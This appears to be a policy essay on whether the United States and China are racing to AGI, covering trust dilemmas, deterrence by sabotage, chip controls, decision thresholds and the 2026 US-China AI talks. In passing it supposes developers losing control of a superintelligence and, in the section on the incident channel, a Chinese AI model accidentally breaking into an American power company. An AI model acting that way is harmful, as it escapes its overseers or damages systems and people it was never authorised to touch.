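In an essay on winning AI arms races, Gwern asks what the United States would do with its victory. If China reached AGI a year later, the United States would have gained little unless it had used that year to make a lasting change. It was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it neither destroyed the Soviet programme nor secured an agreement to control the weapon.

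The question is especially awkward if China is a fast follower, because a follower plans to arrive a few months late. By most measures, public Chinese models are three to eight months behind, so even a year would be longer than the present lead.

The best argument for seeking a lead is that it could give a developer time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety", since a developer must be far ahead to stop and test a dangerous system. AI that speeds up its own development might also turn a lead of one year into a much longer one. But the possibility of a hidden rival project weakens the safety argument, because a government can't confidently take six months for testing if it doesn't know whether its lead is twelve months or two.

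### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw it coming would have good reason to attack first. Developers rushing to build it would be more likely to lose control of it. A government that succeeded would hold so much power that its country's democracy might not survive.

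They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

Whether a government races can depend on how much it trusts its rival to hold back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, a two-sided race 2, and holding back alone 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only when *q* is above two thirds. A government that was 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would hold back, but a false report that lowered its confidence to 60 per cent would make it race.

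If China is a fast follower, this is encouraging, because China is already showing some restraint and the United States mainly has to avoid frightening it. The main difficulty is hidden projects. Outsiders could probably detect a secret rival to Colossus 2, but not a secret laboratory with the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, so neither side could be very sure that the other was holding back. Leaders might also reject the assumption about danger. If they expected to control a superintelligence easily, they would rather race while the other side held back than have both sides hold back, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

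### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected a national crash programme for a different reason. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a rival would respond with spying and cyberattacks, and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, the paper says that supporters of such a programme assume other states will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". The three think the threat of attack could deter every state from trying to monopolise superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and they call the result mutual assured AI malfunction.

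The theory works best for enormous, visible projects. A state can't threaten a laboratory it hasn't found, and the theory gives every state a reason to disperse and hide its chips. The theory also requires good intelligence. If American officials mistook a commercial data centre for a secret AGI site and sabotaged it, they would be attacking a country that wasn't racing. The best reply to these objections is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without the theory, so they should agree in advance on what would provoke an attack.

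### Keeping a lead through chip controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most developed recent case for keeping the United States ahead of China. The company wants the US government to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a close race would itself be dangerous, because companies on both sides would release models too early and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

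Anthropic expects a continuing contest and doesn't claim that China is sprinting to AGI. It dislikes the word "race" because that suggests a finish line. Anthropic's proposal would also affect a fast follower, which needs chips to serve customers and strong American models to imitate. Controls could keep China from building a hidden rival to Colossus 2, but they would do little to prevent a hidden copy of Horinger, which would need only a small share of the country's chips.

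The best reply is that American companies would still be racing each other. An 18-month lead over Moonshot doesn't let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI is only one month behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Without such measures, the companies might use up the whole lead competing with each other. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, since they protect its sales.

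Controls may also make China more determined. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that American policy moved from a general worry about misuse of AI to a fear that China would gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first. Kritik Bakis points out that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it is to catch up. If catching up became much harder, China might give up on the most advanced AI, or it might decide that it had to lead. Nobody knows which it would do, and this is the main uncertainty about the policy.

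### Companies that promote the race

AI companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, and some told officials about a Chinese AGI project long before there was any good evidence of one. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. *The New Yorker*, which Transformer cites for this account, also reported that one official eventually decided the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

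Transformer gives many later examples. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition could make the United States fall behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal, one of which is to loosen copyright rules. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Within two months he had co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a crash programme.

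Companies use competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. This suggests that companies would talk about a race whatever China was doing, so their warnings are weak evidence that China is racing. It doesn't prove that either company is insincere or that China isn't racing.

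Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The article thus criticises ideas that its own funder helped to spread, which makes its account somewhat more credible.

Even if there is a race, it is a weak argument against safety rules. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the rules' effect on the competition with China is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, a government could accept most of the warnings about China and still require companies to test their models.

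### The costs of two errors

A government that wrongly concludes that China has an AGI project may spend tens of billions of dollars, skip safety tests to save time, and provoke the race it feared. A government that misses a real project could be unable to stop attacks on its computer networks or, if AGI does bring lasting dominance, could lose its independence.

A simple rule shows how probable a project has to be before a response is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability of a project, *B* the harm that the response would prevent if the project is real, and *F* the harm it would cause if there is no project. The government should respond if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

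*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

*B* depends on how bad it would be to miss the project and on how much of that harm the response would actually prevent.

| Harm from missing a project, compared with a false alarm | Minimum probability if the response prevents all the harm | Minimum probability if it prevents a third |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as great | 25% | 50% |
| 9 times as great | 10% | 25% |
| 27 times as great | 3.6% | 10% |

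In the earlier illustration, the probability of a large hidden project was 3.6 per cent after the failed search. At that probability, a crash programme would make sense only if missing the project were at least 27 times as harmful as a false alarm and the programme prevented all of the harm. It almost certainly wouldn't prevent all of it, because an American laboratory can't switch off a Chinese one.

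A false alarm could be as catastrophic as a missed project, because a race could end in a war or an uncontrollable AI. This weakens the argument some people would make that the loss from missing a project is great enough to justify a race at any probability. A precaution with minor downsides needs far less evidence. Suppose the harm from missing a project would be 1,000 times as great as the precaution's downsides, and the precaution would prevent a tenth of that harm. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability that the project exists is above 1 per cent.

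### Stokes's call to prepare for intervention

Jacob Stokes, who finds a mixture of motives in China's approach to AGI, made nine recommendations to the US government in his August 2026 report for CNAS. Several are uncontroversial. He wants officials to balance short-term and long-term investments in AI, keep American technology and money out of Chinese AI, and open diplomatic channels that cover AGI. He also wants them to track the inputs to AGI, offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy, counter the spread of authoritarian digital systems, and reduce the harm to society from disruption.

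His other two proposals attracted the attention. He recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

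In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) mocked this as a plan to bomb Chinese data centres "to smithereens". Wilkins quotes Stokes describing how a trailing state might sabotage the leading state's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

The mockery is partly unfair. Stokes proposed an exercise, and officials who took part could conclude that an attack would never be worth the risk. It would be better for them to learn this before a crisis. But the criticism points to a real danger. Chinese officials can read the recommendation too, and it gives them a reason to hide and disperse their chips, which would make American intelligence worse. The exercise would also depend on the kind of judgement that American agencies got wrong about Iraq in 2002, so participants should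 have to consider a scenario in which the suspected project doesn't exist.

Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for force. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. If he is right, the United States could respond to a Chinese AGI after it appeared, and would have less reason to attack beforehand.

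### Policies that make sense either way

A good policy should help if China has a hidden project, have few downsides if it doesn't, and not look to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

Better security at AI laboratories comes closest to being useful whatever China is doing. A small hidden laboratory could gain more from stealing the weights of an advanced American model than from years of its own research. Better security would also deny a fast follower an easy way to catch up. If nobody in China was trying to steal models, it would still protect the laboratories from criminals. Locks and staff vetting are also clearly defensive, so they should cause less alarm than a national programme would.

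Tracking chips, electricity and key researchers can reveal a real project or calm fears about an imaginary one. Tracking can't find everything, but it would make the largest projects harder to hide. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy built on the same reasoning. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND wants the United States to develop options now that it may need later, including a clearer view of computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

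Direct talks take little effort and can correct mistaken beliefs before either side acts on them. They can't prove that a government has no secret project, and a government that had one would have good reason to attend. But an official who can ask about a suspicious site may learn something from the answer or from a refusal to give one.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The two governments began formal talks on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel. The first dialogue took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

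During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an American official who uses it isn't necessarily talking about machines that surpass people.

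The incident channel would be the most useful part in a crisis. If a Chinese model accidentally broke into an American power company, a quick explanation could stop Washington from treating the break-in as an attack by a secret project. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

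Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, but announced the next day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs records.

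Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement, and neither side has explained how anyone would check it.

The competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy. Neither government appears to have announced whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit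 in Miami.
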